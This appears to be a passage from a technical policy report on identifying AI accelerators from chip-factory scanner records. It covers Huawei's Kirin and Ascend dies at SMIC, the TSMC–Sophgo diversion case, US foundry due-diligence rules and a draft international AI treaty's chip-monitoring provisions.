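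An EUV exposure no longer shows that a wafer carries logic either. TechInsights' *Revolutionary 32 Gb DRAM Chip* reports that Micron made a 32 Gb chip on its 1β process without EUV, but Mouser's *Micron 1γ DRAM Node-Based DDR5 Memory* lists EUV among the features of the next generation. An EUV exposure might therefore help to tell those two Micron processes apart.

Memory chips should still have few wiring layers after these changes, because a memory array repeats the same connections millions of times. Logic with very dense transistors needs many wiring layers to connect them in irregular ways. A wafer that gets several very fine layers and then only three or four layers of wiring is very likely memory, whether the factory used single exposures, quadruple patterning or EUV. Die size is weaker evidence because many cheap logic chips are also small, though they usually lack the fine layers.

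### Looking for high-bandwidth memory

In December 2024, the agency said that China's own advanced AI chips relied on imported HBM, so it would be valuable to identify when a Chinese factory starts making it.

HBM can use the same DRAM process as ordinary memory. The cell-array exposures would then have the same pupils and similar doses, and the inspector would have to look for other differences between the products.

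The dies in an HBM stack are large for DRAM. If each measures about 100 mm², at most eight fit in a field. But ordinary memory dies can be large too. Micron's 32 Gb chip is significantly larger than its 16 Gb version. According to All About Circuits' *ISSCC 2024*, Samsung doubled the capacity of a memory chip by making the die 1.5 times as wide and 1.33 times as tall, which doubles its area. At the density of the Samsung phone memory, a 32 Gb die would measure about 73 mm², and at most 11 would fit in a field. An inspector who found eight dies per field would have reason to look closer, but only weak evidence that the chips were for HBM.

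Grouping the factory's DRAM lots by reticle ID would separate HBM dies from other products. If two groups go through nearly the same sequence of exposures, but one has larger dies and an extra coarse exposure before the wiring, that exposure could be for through-silicon vias. These vias are micrometres wide and don't need an advanced scanner.

This would be decent evidence of memory designed for stacking. It wouldn't prove that the product was HBM, because the Samsung chip, which is ordinary server memory, also has through-silicon vias. The number of vias might settle the matter, but it is part of the pattern on the reticle. The share of light that the reticle lets through would be a poor guide, because 3,000 vias, each 5 µm wide, would cover only 0.06 percent of a 100 mm² die, and alignment marks could easily let through a similar amount of light.

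Etching records would be more useful here. The January 2025 rule controls etching machines designed for through-silicon vias at least ten times as deep as they are wide. A log from one of these machines would confirm what the coarse exposure was for.

The dies become HBM only after the scanner has finished with them. The chipmaker or another company thins the wafers to expose the ends of the vias, then stacks and joins the dies, often on top of a separate control die that may come from a logic process. This work can happen in a different building from the scanner. To show that a wafer lot became HBM, an inspector would have to follow it into the packaging plant and find out how many dies went into each stack.

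## Huawei's phone processors and AI accelerators made on one process

Huawei designs Kirin processors for phones and Ascend accelerators for AI data centres. SMIC makes chips of both kinds on its 7 nm-class processes, and Patel and colleagues give the Kirin 9000S and the Ascend 910B as examples. Wafers of the two chips go through much the same exposures on the same immersion scanners, so the evidence that distinguishes 7 nm wafers from 28 nm ones can't show whether a wafer holds Kirin or Ascend chips.

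The 910B's die, however, is about six times as large as the Kirin 9000S's, and a scanner's records have to include the layout of its exposure fields. An inspector would need more than a field's outline to infer die size from that layout, because six small dies can fill almost exactly the same rectangle as one large die. Huawei's newest accelerators also use smaller dies, which weakens the link between die size and product.

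### Die sizes from 2023 to 2026

| Chip | Use | SMIC process | Die | Dies per 26 × 33 mm field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9000S | Phone | N+2 | 10.66 × 10.39 mm | 6 |
| Kirin 9030 | Phone | N+3 | About 140 mm² | 4 or 6 |
| Kirin 9050 Pro | Phone | N+3 and N+2 | Two of 11.13 × 10.84 mm | 6 |
| Ascend 910B | AI | 7 nm-class | 21.32 × 31.22 mm | 1 |
| Ascend 950 | AI | N+3 | Two of about 400 mm² | 1 or 2 |

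The Kirin 9000S dimensions come from TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, n+2) Transistor Characterization Analysis*. The usual area figure, 107 mm², covers only the area inside the seal around the circuit. The full die is 111 mm².

Tom's Hardware gives dimensions for the 910B that work out to an area of 666 mm², and says the chip was probably made on N+1. But Patel and colleagues write that SMIC made Huawei's main AI die on N+2 and N+3. This disagreement doesn't affect the die's dimensions.

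According to the research group Epoch AI, the newest accelerator, the Ascend 950, has two compute dies of about 400 mm² each, made on N+3. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's most capable AI chip of 2025, used two dies of about 665 mm² each. Ahmad and Wagner found that the Kirin 9030 phone processor is also made on N+3, so it and the Ascend 950 are the best current example of the problem.

The Kirin 9050 Pro, which went on sale in September 2026, consists of two stacked dies. *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that one die does the computing and the other holds cache memory. A commentator who studied the die photographs attributes the computing die to N+3 and the memory die to N+2. *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* (Downing, 2026) describes the lower die as mostly cache and input/output circuits. In scanner records, this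 one phone chip would probably look like two products of the same size made on two processes.

### How many dies fit in a field

A standard 26 × 33 mm field holds six Kirin 9000S dies, with two across the width (2 × 10.66 = 21.32 mm) and three along the length (3 × 10.39 = 31.17 mm). Dividing the field's area of 858 mm² by the area of the die gives seven, which is too many because the dies have to sit in rows and columns. The same field holds one 910B die.

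The block of six Kirin dies therefore measures 21.32 × 31.17 mm. The single Ascend die is the same width and 0.05 mm longer, at 21.32 × 31.22 mm.

Cutting lanes change this very little. If each die needs an extra 0.05 mm in both directions, the scanner would step by 21.42 × 31.32 mm for the Kirin and 21.37 × 31.27 mm for the Ascend. A job file could easily record that 0.05 mm difference, but an inspector could use it only with exact reference values for both products, and the two ways of measuring the Kirin die differ by 0.16 mm on each side.

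The match is partly luck, but large fields are normal for small dies too, because printing several dies per exposure saves scanner time. If SMIC printed the Kirin 9000S one die at a time, each layer would need more than 500 exposures per wafer instead of about 100.

Six Kirin 9050 Pro dies can also fit in one field, but only in one orientation, because three of the longer sides end to end would measure 33.39 mm, which is too long for the field. A field of six would measure about 22.3 × 32.5 mm. An inspector who mistook the field for a single die would conclude that the phone chip was larger than the 910B.

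The number of Kirin 9030 dies that fit in one exposure field depends on the die's shape as well as its area. A square die of 140 mm² has sides of 11.8 mm, so only four would fit. If the die measured 12.9 × 10.9 mm, which is nearly the same area, six would fit.

The field's outline sets some limits on die size. No die can be larger than its field unless the factory joins several exposures, and a factory that fills its fields leaves a gap only when it is too small for another row or column of dies. The original Ascend 910 measured 14.6 × 31.25 mm, so its field would have 11.4 mm of unused width. An inspector could infer that the dies were wider than 11.4 mm and that the field held only one column. The Kirin 9000S leaves gaps of 4.7 mm and 1.8 mm, which rule out very few die sizes.

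### Telling six dies from one

The simplest way to decide between the two possibilities is to look up the number of dies per cell in the job file. An entry of six would be strong evidence of six dies, but an entry of one would be weak evidence of a single die, because a factory can leave the real count out.

The exposure log shows which edge fields the scanner printed, which is independent evidence of how many dies each field holds. Suppose the step is 21.4 × 31.3 mm, one field is centred on a 300 mm wafer, and the outer 3 mm of the wafer is unusable, so that 85 complete fields fit. If each field holds one large die, printing incomplete fields yields no more chips. If each holds six small dies, 16 incomplete fields contain another 44 whole dies, and printing them would raise the output from 510 dies to 554.

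A factory may also print every field that touches the usable area, 133 in all, because bare patches at the edge can upset the etching and polishing of the dies next to them. The three counts have different value as evidence:

- A count of 101 fields strongly suggests six dies per field, especially if the 16 extra ones are exactly those that contain whole small dies.
- A count of 85 is fairly good evidence of one large die, since a factory with small dies would be giving up 8 percent of its output. A factory short of scanner time might accept that loss, because the extra exposures yield fewer than three dies each.
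- A count of 133 doesn't help to separate the two cases.

The positions of alignment marks could also show whether a field holds one die or six. Factories prefer to put these marks in the cutting lanes, where they take no space from the circuit, and UCSB Nanofab's *ASML Job Set-up procedure for Standard Jobs* suggests putting them in the lanes at the edge of the cell. A field with one die has lanes only around the outside, while a field with two columns and three rows of dies also has a lane down the middle and two across it, about 5.2 mm above and below the centre. Several marks along these inner lanes would be strong evidence of six dies. A single mark near the centre would be weaker evidence, because some factories put small marks inside the die. If all the marks are around the outside, the inspector learns little, since a factory can leave the inner lanes empty of marks.

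The scanner's map of the wafer's height might also help. Dense and sparse parts of a circuit tend to end up at slightly different heights, so a field with six identical dies should show the same height pattern six times. This would be good evidence if the factory kept the maps and the pattern was clear enough to see.

### Large dies in other products

If a field holds one large die, that die isn't necessarily an AI accelerator. The table gives approximate die areas for some other products.

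| Product | Type | Die area | Dies per field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | Graphics card | 609 mm² | 1 |
| Intel fifth-generation Xeon | Server processor | Two of 763 mm² | 1 |
| Intel Stratix 10 | Programmable chip | 560 mm² | 1 |
| Nvidia NVSwitch, third generation | Network switch | 294 mm² | 1 or 2, depending on its shape |

The customer can rearrange the programmable chip's circuit after buying it. Like the graphics and server dies, the chip takes up more than half the area of a field, so a second copy can't fit.

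Huawei also designs Kunpeng server processors and switch and router chips, which Ahmad and Wagner list alongside Kirin and Ascend. According to Huawei, a cabinet of its Atlas 950 system holds 64 Ascend 950DT accelerators and 16 server processors with up to 96 cores each. An inspector should therefore expect server processors wherever accelerators are in demand. If the server processor has one large die and the accelerator's dies share a field in pairs, the one-die test would pick out the server processor and miss the accelerator.

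### Accelerators made from small dies

A designer can split an accelerator into several dies, called chiplets, and join them in one package. AMD's MI300X has eight compute dies of about 115 mm² each, which is close to the size of a phone processor. Six of these dies could fit in one exposure field if their shape allowed it, and an inspector who relied on die size would probably classify them as phone chips.

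The Ascend 950 is a borderline case. Half a field is 429 mm², so two 400 mm² dies could fit in one field if each measured, for example, 25 × 16 mm. Only one would fit if the dies were 20 mm squares. SMIC has good reason to prefer the 25 × 16 mm shape, because the square die would need about twice as many exposures per wafer. An inspector who found two dies in a 25 × 32 mm field could still conclude that they were much larger than a phone chip, but a test that only checked whether the field held one die would miss them.

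Huawei probably chose smaller dies to get more working chips from each wafer. Epoch AI explains that yield falls exponentially with die area when defects are spread evenly. With an illustrative 0.2 defects per square centimetre, about 80 percent of Kirin 9000S dies would be free of defects, compared with 45 percent of 400 mm² dies and 26 percent of 910B dies. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) predicted low yields for data-centre chips on N+3 because they are much larger than phone chips. Manufacturers with an immature process, like SMIC, have the most to gain from avoiding large dies, which makes it harder for an inspector to identify AI chips by die size.

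Salvaging imperfect dies reduces this pressure. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) describe many variants of the Ascend 950 with different numbers of working cores. They also timed memory access from each core of a 950PR, and the results fell into two groups that matched the two dies. An inspector could use a similar test to confirm how many compute dies a finished accelerator contains without cutting it open.

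These variants would share their reticles, so they would look the same in scanner records. The same is true of the two main versions, the 950PR and the 950DT, which Epoch AI says use the same compute die with different memory. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei is also splitting the next generation, the Ascend 960, into two parts. If the parts have different compute dies, they should appear in the records as two groups of reticles.

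Like AMD's MI300X, the original Ascend 910 combined dies from different process nodes. TechInsights describes it as a 456 mm² compute die paired with a 168 mm² input/output die, the latter probably made on a 12 or 16 nm process. Wafers of the input/output die would fail both a test for large dies and a test for 7 nm, even though they were also made for an AI accelerator.

An interposer could help an inspector find these multi-die products. It is a thin piece, usually silicon with dense copper wiring, that sits under the compute and memory dies and connects them. Tom's Hardware estimates that a rumoured four-die Ascend 910D would need about 4,020 mm² of silicon, nearly five times the area of a scanner's exposure field. If one silicon interposer carried all of it, the factory would have to join several exposures side by side to print the wiring. Such a large, coarse pattern would be a good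 reason to look for an accelerator. However, a packaging company might have the records, and some graphics and programmable chips also use interposers.

### What a one-die field implies

The probability that a wafer with a one-die field carries accelerators depends on how common accelerators are among the wafers the inspector examines. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 percent of the wafers carry accelerators, 90 percent of those have one-die fields, and 15 percent of the other wafers do too. The table applies these percentages to 2,000 wafers, then repeats the calculation with the share of accelerator wafers lowered to 5 percent.

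| | 30% accelerators | 5% accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator wafers with one-die fields | 540 of 600 | 90 of 100 |
| Other wafers with one-die fields | 210 of 1,400 | 285 of 1,900 |
| Chance that a one-die field means an accelerator | 540 / 750 = 72% | 90 / 375 = 24% |

The test is equally good in both columns because a one-die field is six times as likely on an accelerator wafer as on another wafer. At the lower base rate, most one-die fields still belong to other products because those products account for so many more wafers.

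Node evidence is useful here even though it can't separate Kirin from Ascend. If a factory also makes a lot of 28 nm chips, accelerators might be 5 percent of all its wafers but 30 percent of its 7 nm-class wafers. By first setting aside the older processes, the inspector would start from the higher base rate. (The 15 percent would probably change as well, because the remaining wafers carry a different mix of products.)

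To raise the 72 percent, the inspector would need a different kind of evidence, such as a mask order or a chip from the finished lot. Better evidence about the field wouldn't help, because the 210 other wafers do carry one large die each, and the edge fields and marks would only confirm that. Finding the same layout on a thousand more wafers with the same reticle IDs wouldn't help either, since they all carry the same product.

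The 90 percent figure may also be far too high for Huawei. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is about 1.07 million Ascend 950s and 430,000 Ascend 910Cs. At the die sizes above, the 910C accounts for about 40 percent of the compute silicon. If each exposure field holds two 950 dies but only one 910C die, roughly 40 percent of accelerator wafers would have one-die fields, ignoring differences in yield.

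If the 90 percent input is lowered to 40 percent and the others stay the same, a one-die field implies a 53 percent chance of an accelerator. The change matters more for wafers with several dies per field. Their chance of carrying accelerators rises from 5 percent to 23 percent, so the inspector could no longer set them aside. SMIC's own figure may be worse still, because TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's dies.

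### High-NA EUV and the half-size field

The newest EUV scanners have an NA of 0.55 and a smaller exposure field. Their optics shrink the pattern eightfold in one direction instead of the usual fourfold, so a standard-size reticle covers only 26 × 16.5 mm, or 429 mm². Maruccia reports in *ASML's most advanced EUV machine is now central to Intel's comeback strategy* that Intel's EXE:5200B has passed acceptance testing and that the memory maker SK Hynix has installed one too. SMIC has no EUV scanners, so the smaller field doesn't affect the test for the chips it makes for Huawei.

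A one-die field is weaker evidence of a large die on a High-NA scanner than on a standard one, because a High-NA field can't fit two dies larger than about 215 mm². Even the 294 mm² network switch would be printed one to a field. The inspector should therefore judge die size from the layers that the factory prints on standard scanners. Chipmakers will probably use High-NA for only a few critical layers, so the same wafer should have plenty of layers printed with full-size fields.

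The High-NA layers can still help distinguish one large die from several small ones. If a factory with these machines printed chips the size of the Kirin 9000S and the Ascend 910B, each High-NA exposure could print one row of two Kirin-sized dies, so three exposures with the same reticle would cover one standard field. The pattern would then repeat every 10.4 mm, which would be very strong evidence against a die 31 mm long.

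The large die wouldn't fit in a High-NA field, so the factory would have to print its two halves with two reticles and join them in the middle. The log would show the reticles alternating across the wafer, with their fields side by side rather than on top of each other as in multi-patterning. An inspector who found alternating reticles on a High-NA layer and single fields twice as long on the other layers could be fairly confident that the die was too large for one High-NA exposure.

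Joining two halves is difficult because the fine wires have to meet at the boundary. Maruccia gives the EXE:5200B's overlay accuracy as 0.7 nm, which should help. Designers can also avoid the boundary by keeping every die below 429 mm². If many do, more accelerators will consist of several medium-sized dies.

### What layer counts and metal options would add

A factory usually lets its customers choose the number and thickness of the upper wiring layers, and these choices are called metal options. Ahmad and Wagner's comparison of two phone chips showed that upper wiring varies with the design, so it is the most promising place to look for differences between products made on one process.

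TechInsights counts 13 metal layers in Huawei's Kirin 9000S phone processor. According to Wccftech, the later Kirin 9020 has the same wiring stack and minimum dimensions, but its die is 15 percent larger than that of its predecessor, the Kirin 9010. An inspector couldn't tell these phone chips apart by counting layers but might notice the change in field size.

An accelerator may need more or thicker upper wiring to distribute its power, as may a large server processor or graphics chip. For large dies, the inspector would therefore learn little from a layer count that wasn't already clear from die size. The count could be more useful for small dies. If one group of lots had phone-sized dies but much heavier power wiring than the factory's known phone chips, the inspector would have reason to suspect accelerator chiplets.

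Reference chips would make the comparison more precise. If analysts reconstructed the masks of an Ascend 950, as TechInsights did for the Kirin 9030 Pro, they could see which layers differ between the two chips on N+3. The inspector could then look for reticles that matched the Ascend in die size, number of exposures and upper wiring. A match on all three would be much stronger evidence than a one-die field, although a revised design or another metal option could prevent a match.

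Extra layers for stacking are a poor sign of an accelerator, because phone processors can have them too. AMD's MI350X accelerator has compute dies stacked on dies that handle cache and connections, and Huawei's Kirin 9050 Pro phone processor now has a stack as well. Epoch AI doesn't expect an Ascend accelerator to use Huawei's version of this technique until 2030. For the next few years, if an inspector found the exposures for joining stacked logic dies on a Huawei wafer, they would have better reason to suspect a phone processor than an accelerator.

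## The Huawei dies TSMC made on an order from Sophgo

In 2023 and 2024, TSMC made large numbers of dies that ended up in Huawei's Ascend accelerators, although it had stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020. The orders came from Sophgo, a Chinese chip design company that presented the dies as its own product. TSMC knew the process node and die size and held the mask data for every layer, far more information than an inspector would get from scanner records. It still did not discover the connection to Huawei until an outside laboratory opened an accelerator.

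### From the order to the teardown

Sophgo was a plausible customer. heise online's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators* describes it as a specialist in AI chips for tasks such as video analysis. The head of Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency-mining machines, reportedly co-founded Sophgo. Bitmain depends on TSMC for its own chips, so heise thought it would be surprising if the company had risked that supply to help Huawei.

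TSMC had the mask data, but its staff may not have studied the circuit. The Bureau of Industry and Security notes that contracts can prohibit a foundry from analysing a customer's design file, and that it is hard to judge a chip's performance from the file.

In October 2024, TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B and found a die made by TSMC. According to The Japan Times (2024), TechInsights told TSMC before publishing, and TSMC notified the US Commerce Department. TSMC then matched the die to Sophgo's design and suspended shipments to the company, as PhoneArena's *U.S. will blacklist company whose TSMC chip was discovered* reports. Sophgo denied any direct business with Huawei and sent TSMC a report on its internal investigation, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*.

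Li gives a slightly different account in *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns*. In it, TSMC alerted the US government after receiving a suspicious order that resembled the Huawei processor. If that is right, TSMC could recognise the design from an order once it knew what to look for.

*The Chip Blockade Tightens* (Harrison, 2024) describes how the US ordered TSMC in November 2024 to stop shipping chips at 7 nm and below to China. In January 2025, the Commerce Department added Sophgo to the Entity List and issued a due-diligence rule for foundries. TSMC's own punishment is still unsettled. In an August 2026 letter, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026) wrote that TSMC could be fined $1 billion, and that it had stopped doing business with some other companies because of similar suspicions.

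### How many dies

Estimates of the quantity vary widely. In October 2024, Patel and colleagues wrote in SemiAnalysis that Huawei had obtained thousands of wafers through Sophgo and other design firms, which they called a low volume compared with the tens of thousands SMIC had run for the same accelerator. By April 2025, SemiAnalysis had reversed its view, writing that TSMC had made the vast majority of the dies in the 910B and 910C and that Huawei had bought about $500 million of wafers through Sophgo. The House Select Committee on China repeats the $500 million figure and refers to "millions" of dies, but gives no exact count.

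A wafer has room for about 85 dies of the 910B's size. Two million dies would take about 23,500 wafers even if every die worked, which doesn't fit the original estimate of thousands of wafers. The later figures are at least consistent with each other. At an assumed price of $10,000 per wafer, $500 million would buy 50,000 wafers, or about 4.25 million dies before subtracting the defective ones.

The sources also differ on dates. Fedasiuk and Torres write that most of the 800,000 accelerators Huawei reportedly shipped in 2025 used TSMC wafers imported before US sanctions took effect. The committee's letter dates Sophgo's orders to 2023 and 2024, at least three years after the ban on supplying Huawei. Fedasiuk and Torres may mean a later set of sanctions, but they don't specify.

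TSMC could probably determine the number of wafers from its scanner logs. Once it had matched the die to one design, it could look up the IDs of that design's reticles, including any spare or revised ones, and count every wafer exposed through them. The count would give the number of dies printed, but not how many worked or reached Huawei.

### What the chip was, who designed it and who would use it

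TSMC knew it was making a very large die on a 7 nm process. It also had the layout, from which a specialist could have worked out much of the die's function. Scanner records could have shown the approximate node and perhaps that each field held one large die, but not whether that die was an accelerator.

Scanner records would not have identified Huawei as the designer. A reticle ID would at best lead back to the customer on the order, which was Sophgo, and a layout need not identify the company that drew it. An engineer who knew Huawei's earlier chips might have recognised some of the circuit blocks, but only from the design file or a photograph of the die, and scanner records contain neither.

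Even a complete set of TSMC's manufacturing records couldn't have shown who the end user was. If Sophgo had kept the dies and sold them in its own servers, every exposure would have been the same, because the two cases differ only in what happened after the wafers left the factory.

The concealed customer was only part of the problem. In its letter, the committee said the loophole let Chinese companies lie about both a chip's specifications and its end user. Sophgo was itself Chinese, so an honest account of the die's performance would probably have triggered a licence requirement even if nobody had suspected Huawei.

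### Comparing the order with a known Ascend die

If an inspector had compared TSMC's scanner records with an Ascend die while TSMC was still filling the orders, the result would have depended on which Ascend die the inspector used.

TSMC had made the original Ascend 910 before the 2020 ban, so it already had one reference for comparison. The new die was almost exactly as long but 6.7 mm wider, so a search for fields of the same size would have missed it. The reticle history wouldn't have helped either, because a new design needs new masks with new IDs.

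A 910B would have been a much better reference. Both dimensions of the field should have matched to within about 0.1 mm, after allowing for the cutting lanes. If the widths of one-die fields were spread evenly between 13 and 26 mm and the lengths between 16.5 and 33 mm, about one unrelated product in 5,400 would match that closely. The true rate is probably higher because designers often push large dies towards the same limits. Coincidences happen, as with the block of six Kirin 9000S dies.

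The layer sequence would have added less, because apart from the upper wiring layers, a match would mostly have confirmed the node.

A match on all of this should have raised an alarm, in the sense of giving someone a good reason to open the design file. It wouldn't have proved that the die was Huawei's. The comparison would have needed several pieces of reference data:

- The 910B's dimensions, measured on a die from an opened accelerator.
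- Its layer sequence on TSMC's process. A sequence from a die that SMIC had made would differ even if the circuit did the same job.
- The field sizes of other large products at TSMC, to estimate how often an innocent order would match.
- An image of the die's wiring, to compare with the mask data after a match.

A laboratory can't measure an accelerator until someone has sold one, which limits how early this method can work. If the first 910Bs already contained TSMC's dies, the first wafers had left TSMC before there could be a reference to compare them with. But the orders continued into a second year, so a comparison could still have stopped some of the later orders.

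Before the teardown, press reports had named SMIC as the 910B's manufacturer, so an inspector at TSMC had little reason to look for the chip there. The method would have worked only if someone routinely compared every large die with every restricted product, including products reportedly made elsewhere. Huawei could also have defeated the match on size by adding half a millimetre of blank silicon to the die's width, which would have increased its area by about 2 percent.

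### The foundry due-diligence rule

The January 2025 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security tries to avoid relying on the customer's description. It applies to two kinds of company: "front-end fabricators", which make chips that others have designed, and packaging companies, which assemble and test the finished dies. As issued, it works as follows:

1. The foundry or packager checks whether the chip is advanced logic, meaning that it comes from a 16/14 nm node or below or has transistors that aren't flat.
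2. If so, the rule presumes that the chip is a restricted AI chip for data centres. The company needs a licence to export it anywhere in the world unless it can overcome the presumption.
3. The company can overcome it by showing that an approved or authorised designer is responsible for the chip.
4. Otherwise, a foundry that packages the chip itself, outside China and other arms-embargoed destinations, can attest that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
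5. An approved packaging company can make the same attestation instead.

The first list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD and Apple. An authorised designer must be based in Taiwan or certain allied countries, have no parent company in an arms-embargoed destination, and agree to give the foundry information about itself and its chips. The foundry must report this information to the US government every quarter, along with the names and quantities of the chips. The vetting form covers warning signs such as a customer that seems to be overpaying or a shipping company listed as the final destination.

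For exports in 2025 and 2026, the limit is 30 billion transistors, with or without high-bandwidth memory in the package. If the package has no such memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. The published text gives no separate figure for 2028.

Either transistor attestation has to come from the company that did the packaging rather than from the customer, because the packager knows how many dies went into the package. The government initially approved 24 packagers, including TSMC, Intel and Samsung.

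The foundry can estimate the number of transistors fairly simply, by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre. The estimate may be much higher than the true count, but if it is below the limit, the true count must be too. For borderline cases, the foundry can get a better estimate by running standard software on the design file.

This test would have caught the 910B die. At 666 mm², it would reach 30 billion transistors at an average density of only 45 million per square millimetre. Nvidia's A100, also made on TSMC's 7 nm family, has 54.2 billion transistors on 826 mm², or about 66 million per square millimetre. At that density, the 910B die would have about 44 billion.

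That estimate also helps explain why an earlier warning sign was too weak. Since October 2023, US guidance had told foundries to investigate items with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. A package with one 44-billion-transistor die would have been below that threshold. The agency later acknowledged that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could still exceed the performance limits. A foundry that didn't control the packaging also couldn't be sure whether the customer would add memory or a second die.

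### How much of the rule a scanner log could test

The agency chose the node and the transistor count because companies in the supply chain can verify them. Scanner records contain useful evidence about both but very little about the other conditions.

| Condition in the January 2025 rule | What scanner records could contribute |
|---|---|
| 16/14 nm or below, or transistors that aren't flat | Good indirect evidence from the layer sequence |
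| Approved or authorised designer | Nothing |
| Transistor count of one die | An upper limit, from the die area and the known density of the process |
| Transistor count of the whole package | Nothing about how many dies it will contain |
| No high-bandwidth memory | Nothing direct |
| Packaging by the foundry or an approved company | Nothing |

At the density of 107.7 million transistors per square millimetre quoted earlier for TSMC's N6, a die that shares its field with three others can have at most about 23 billion transistors. An inspector who was confident of both the process and the number of dies per field could therefore rule out a count above 30 billion without seeing the design.

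The legal limit applies to the whole package. Two dies with 23 billion transistors each would together exceed it, but the scanner prints them the same way whether they end up in one package or two. The agency was worried that customers would evade the limit this way, by ordering a die just below the threshold and having a packaging company build it into something more powerful.

### The rule's status in late 2026

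For more than a year, it was unclear whether the whole rule was still in force. Its worldwide licence requirement had first appeared in a separate regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department said in May 2025 it would not enforce. The House Select Committee on China warned that foundries could conclude that the due-diligence requirements no longer applied either, and asked the department to clarify. As far as the committee knew, TSMC and other foundries were still following those requirements.

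The Bureau of Industry and Security responded with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. It formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule and its worldwide licence requirement but keeps the presumption about advanced logic chips. It also removes some routes to overcoming the presumption for designers in destinations that need a licence for AI chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the affected routes now depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent company is based. This makes the approved-packager route much narrower. 이's *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (2026) describes the aim as stopping Chinese companies from getting advanced chips through shell companies in third countries.

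Authorised designers originally had to apply for approved status by 13 April 2026 to keep their standing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) also extended this deadline to 31 December, after which applicants can count as authorised for another 180 days.

The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that TSMC told staff to halt affected Chinese orders at 16 nm and below unless the customer obtains a US licence. TSMC could previously check the computing power and other characteristics of certain Chinese designs and accept those that fell outside the controls, but it can no longer do this for the affected customers. Those customers can generally still order 28 and 40 nm chips, provided the chips don't use high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging.

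These customers can no longer avoid the licence requirement by keeping the die small. Whether they need a licence still depends on the node, which scanner records could help to verify. Beyond that, it depends mostly on who owns the designer, which the records can't show.

### Customer checks or design checks

Patel and colleagues blame TSMC's weak vetting of end customers. There is a good case for this, since an order worth hundreds of millions of dollars from a specialist in video-analysis chips should have led TSMC to ask who would buy the finished products. TSMC's new guidance follows the same reasoning and calls for closer scrutiny of parent companies, major shareholders, packaging providers and shipping routes.

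Sophgo was a real company with its own AI chips, so it could have passed many routine checks. It denied doing business directly with Huawei. If that was true, the dies must have gone through an intermediary, and a search of Sophgo's ownership might have found no link to Huawei. TSMC would have had to track the dies after delivery to detect the diversion.

The Bureau of Industry and Security based its January 2025 rule on a different conclusion, that foundries couldn't reliably tell whether a design exceeded the limits and that customers could exploit this by misrepresenting their chips. On this view, TSMC needed a simple technical test that didn't depend on trusting the customer. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* similarly treats the case as evidence of backdoor access through foundries.

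For the 910B die, the design check seems more reliable, because a die that large on a 7 nm process fails the transistor test whatever name is on the order. But the same test also stops large server and graphics processors, whose designers then need approval or a licence. The check is less reliable for accelerators built from small dies, each of which could pass if the foundry never learned how the customer meant to combine them. To catch these, the foundry would need to know the packager and the customer as well as the design.

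## A draft treaty that requires inspectors to identify AI chips

Export rules leave most of the checking to foundries and their suppliers, but an international treaty on AI could send foreign inspectors into chip factories. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of such a treaty, drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans very large AI training runs and monitors every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators. The plan fails if a country can secretly stockpile accelerators, so Article VI starts the monitoring at the factory.

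### What Article VI would monitor and halt

A technical body would coordinate monitoring of every facility that makes AI chips or could make them. Its inspectors would follow each new AI chip from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly to installation in a declared data centre. They would also monitor the production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If inspectors can't monitor a facility well enough, it would have to stop making AI chips until the technical body is satisfied. The treaty's Executive Council, which would at first consist of only the United States and China, could also cap the number of AI chips made each year.

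The word "potentially" makes the draft treaty cover many factories. SMIC makes phone processors and accelerators on the same process, so a factory like SMIC's would be monitored even if it declared only phone chips.

Members could trade other chips freely among themselves but would need authorisation to sell "advanced" ones to outsiders. The draft counts a chip as advanced if its process is at least as advanced as 28 nm. An inspector might therefore have to decide both whether a chip is an AI chip and whether its process meets the 28 nm threshold. The inspector couldn't use multi-patterning to decide the second, since 28 nm and older processes rarely use it, and would have to estimate pitches from the illumination instead.

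The draft leaves the hardest definitions to an unwritten annex, which would have to define AI chips, the facilities that make them and "relevant hardware", and set out the monitoring methods. For now, the draft defines AI chips as specialised circuits designed primarily for AI, and may also include other hardware that people can repurpose for it. Scher and colleagues concede that "there isn't a bright line" between AI chips and other chips. For data centres, they avoid the problem by adding up the computing capacity of a whole cluster. That doesn't work in a factory, because nobody can measure the operations per second of a half-finished wafer.

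The paper also discusses a simpler treaty that bans the production of new AI chips. Inspectors would still have to distinguish AI chips from other chips to check that the factories left running made only the permitted kinds.

### Whether AI chips are easy to recognise

The commentary on Article VI says that phone chips may be made with the same processes as AI chips, but that the two are "easily differentiated". Current AI chips have a lot of HBM and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. Yet the draft's discussion of historical precedents says that monitoring chip production is complicated because a chip's function is difficult to discern "from outward characteristics".

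The two remarks mostly concern different stages of production. The first applies to a chip that someone can take apart, or whose design they can read. The second follows a description of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors at a factory's gate weigh, or sometimes x-ray, any vehicle large enough to carry a missile. A missile has a distinctive size and weight, but a crate of accelerators looks much like a crate of other electronics.

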